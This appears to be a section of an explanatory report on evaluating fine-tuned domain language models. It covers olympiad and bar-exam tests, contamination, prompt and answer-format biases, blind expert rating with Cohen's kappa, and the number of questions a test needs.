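*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested AstroSage on problems from the US astronomy olympiad, which require a written solution, often with several steps of calculation. GPT-5 marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. On 204 problems without pictures, the large AstroSage scored 33.3%, against 26.0% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The small AstroSage scored 10.1%, below the 12.0% of the older Llama 3 8B Instruct. GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 70.8%.

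Scores fell as the problems got longer. When the researchers read some of the wrong answers, they found cases where the model chose the right physical relation but then left the calculation unfinished, got a unit wrong or ignored a result from an earlier part of the problem. Training on astronomy papers teaches a model the relation but probably does little to prevent these mistakes. AstroSage is also at a disadvantage because it is built on a 2024 model. Nobody has yet given a strong recent model the same training and run this test.

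Less is known about how well fine-tuned models weigh conflicting evidence. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned on patients' outcomes with the original model on 50 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the tuned model's reasoning 84% of the time, partly because the tuned model tied its predictions to the patient's own findings and considered how else the illness might develop. No clinicians took part in the comparison. In the *MedMeta* experiment with reversed abstracts, which contradicted established findings, medical training did not protect MedGemma from being misled.

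None of these comparisons measured whether a model can detect missing information. Mahadi and colleagues removed the right section from some of their prompts, but the models still had to choose one of four answers and could not reply that the law was absent. A clinic can test this with pairs of questions, such as an appeal case with and without the date when the tenant received the decision. The model earns the point only if it calculates the deadline when the date is given and requests the date when it is missing, so it cannot do well by always requesting more information.

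### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

A model's training data may include published test questions. Lama and colleagues could not rule this out for the olympiad problems, which are public. Fine-tuning data can also contain test material. Jeong and colleagues left three models out of the medical knowledge comparisons because their developers had trained them on the same collections of questions. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) keeps its 114 checked questions unpublished so that they don't end up in training data.

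The choice of prompt can also favour one model. Jeong and colleagues tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples for each model and kept the best. When they gave the medical model and the model it was compared with the same prompt, chosen to suit the medical model, Clinical Camel went from winning none of its comparisons on medical knowledge to winning 54.5%. In one case, the two models' best prompts differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer". Across all the medical models, choosing prompts this way and skipping the significance tests raised their share of wins from 9.0% to 74.2%. A firm will make the same mistake if it refines the prompt for its new model but not for the old one.

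The method used to read a model's answers can exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning. Mahadi and colleagues had trained their models to finish with the chosen letter in a fixed format. On 398 bar exam questions, a program that accepted only that format scored the fine-tuned Qwen3.5 2B at 54.0% and its starting model, which rarely used the format, at 4.0%. When the researchers instead took the letter to which each model gave the highest probability, the scores were 54.0% and 51.0%, so most of the 50-point gain came from the change in answer format.

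Even a fair multiple-choice test measures only whether a model can choose the right answer, which it can do by recognising a phrase or ruling out the other options. An expert usually has to compose an answer, deciding what matters, putting the steps in order and leaving out what doesn't apply. The two astronomy tests show how much this difference changes the models' ranking.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Written problems (%) |
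|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.5 | 26.0 |
| AstroSage 70B | 89.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.7 | 65.4 |

AstroSage scored 3 points higher than GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions but 32 points lower on olympiad questions, which required written answers. The olympiad comparison may be slightly unfair to AstroSage, because it reasons step by step only when its instructions turn that on, and the olympiad prompt asked for a concise answer.

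Even general models have done poorly on written law exams. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts gave answers by o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus an average score of 25.6 out of 100. Those models are now old, but fluent writing can hide the same weakness in newer ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, examiners gave every model high marks for style but zero for its use of legal provisions.

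### Blind rating by experts

Experts should judge written answers without knowing which model wrote them. Singh and colleagues showed four agronomists 308 questions, each with an answer from the starting model and one from the tuned model in random order. The agronomists preferred the tuned model's answer 65.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points. They had to pick one even when they saw no real difference, so the result doesn't show how many pairs were nearly equal. A clinic should allow ties and ask separately about accuracy, completeness and tone.

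Experts can also judge qualities that a list of facts doesn't cover. *Specialized Fine-Tuning Helps AI Match Counselor Responses* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which eight clinical experts rated a Chinese counselling model at 1.279 for attunement to the client's feelings, compared with 0.327 for the baseline model.

Adding raters doesn't make up for having too few questions. In a blind test of the small AstroSage, three people compared its answers to 15 questions with Llama's and preferred AstroSage's 73% of the time. That makes 45 ratings, but if AstroSage happened to be strong on a few of the 15 topics, all three people would have favored it on those same questions.

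Some overlap between raters is still necessary, because it shows whether they are applying the same standard. Singh and colleagues gave each agronomist different questions in the preference test, so they could not measure agreement. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers compare the same 100 pairs of letters and agree on 80. One prefers the tuned model 70% of the time and the other 60%. They would agree on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or 0.57. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance, so these lawyers share only a loose standard.

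When raters disagree, the clinic should find out why before averaging their scores. If one of them overlooked a date, a senior lawyer can settle it. If the law is unsettled, both answers should count as right. If they differ over whether the clinic should sue, the clinic has to choose a policy before either model's answer can count as right. Singh and colleagues checked their training answers in a similar way. Two reviewers scored 20% of them, a senior agronomist settled differences of more than one point, and the team accepted alternatives such as organic and chemical treatments. Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on doses, but less often on practices that vary from place to place. The team also mixed in answers that reviewers had already scored, to catch anyone whose standards were drifting.

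When a model marks the answers, the choice of marker affects the result. When GPT-5 marked the olympiad answers, GPT-OSS 20B and AstroSage 70B tied at 33%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers, GPT-OSS got 48.8% and AstroSage 36.3%. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), a model judge and professional lawyers ranked the same model last, but the lawyers ranked the judge's top model second.

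### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the starting model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and the fine-tuned model answers 75%. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 points. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and this one is only 1.1 times as large. The gain could easily be luck.

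But if both models answer the same questions, an easy question is easy for both. The firm can then count flips, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, as in the test for forgetting. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of questions.

Two independent sets of answers would disagree on about 80 of the 200 questions, which gives the same 4.5 points. A model and its fine-tuned version usually disagree less often. In the jargon-spotting test, for example, the two models disagreed on 565 of 2,990 questions, compared with the nearly 1,500 expected if their answers had been independent.

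If training corrected 13 of the 200 answers and spoiled 3, the gain is 10 questions, or 5 points, with a standard error of √(13 + 3) ÷ 200, or 2 points. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. If training corrected 35 answers and spoiled 25, the gain is again 5 points, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 25% of the time.

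A firm can use the same reasoning to plan a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, it needs about

questions = 7.84 × share of questions with disagreement ÷ gain²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the usual allowance for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real gain. For a gain of 5 points, or 0.05, this gives:

| Questions on which the models disagree | Questions needed |
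|---|---|
| 8% | 250 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 40% (independent answers) | 1,250 |

The firm can estimate the disagreement from a pilot of 50 questions. The formula doesn't account for random variation between training runs, so Mahadi and colleagues trained each model three times.

Sorting questions by kind requires an even larger test. If a clinic divides 250 questions equally among recall, vocabulary, applying rules, weighing evidence and noticing gaps, it has 50 of each. With 20% disagreement, it could reliably detect only gains of about 18 points or more in any one kind. Few clinics can write 630 questions of every kind, so it makes sense to concentrate on the one or two kinds that the training was meant to improve and use results on the others to decide what to test next.
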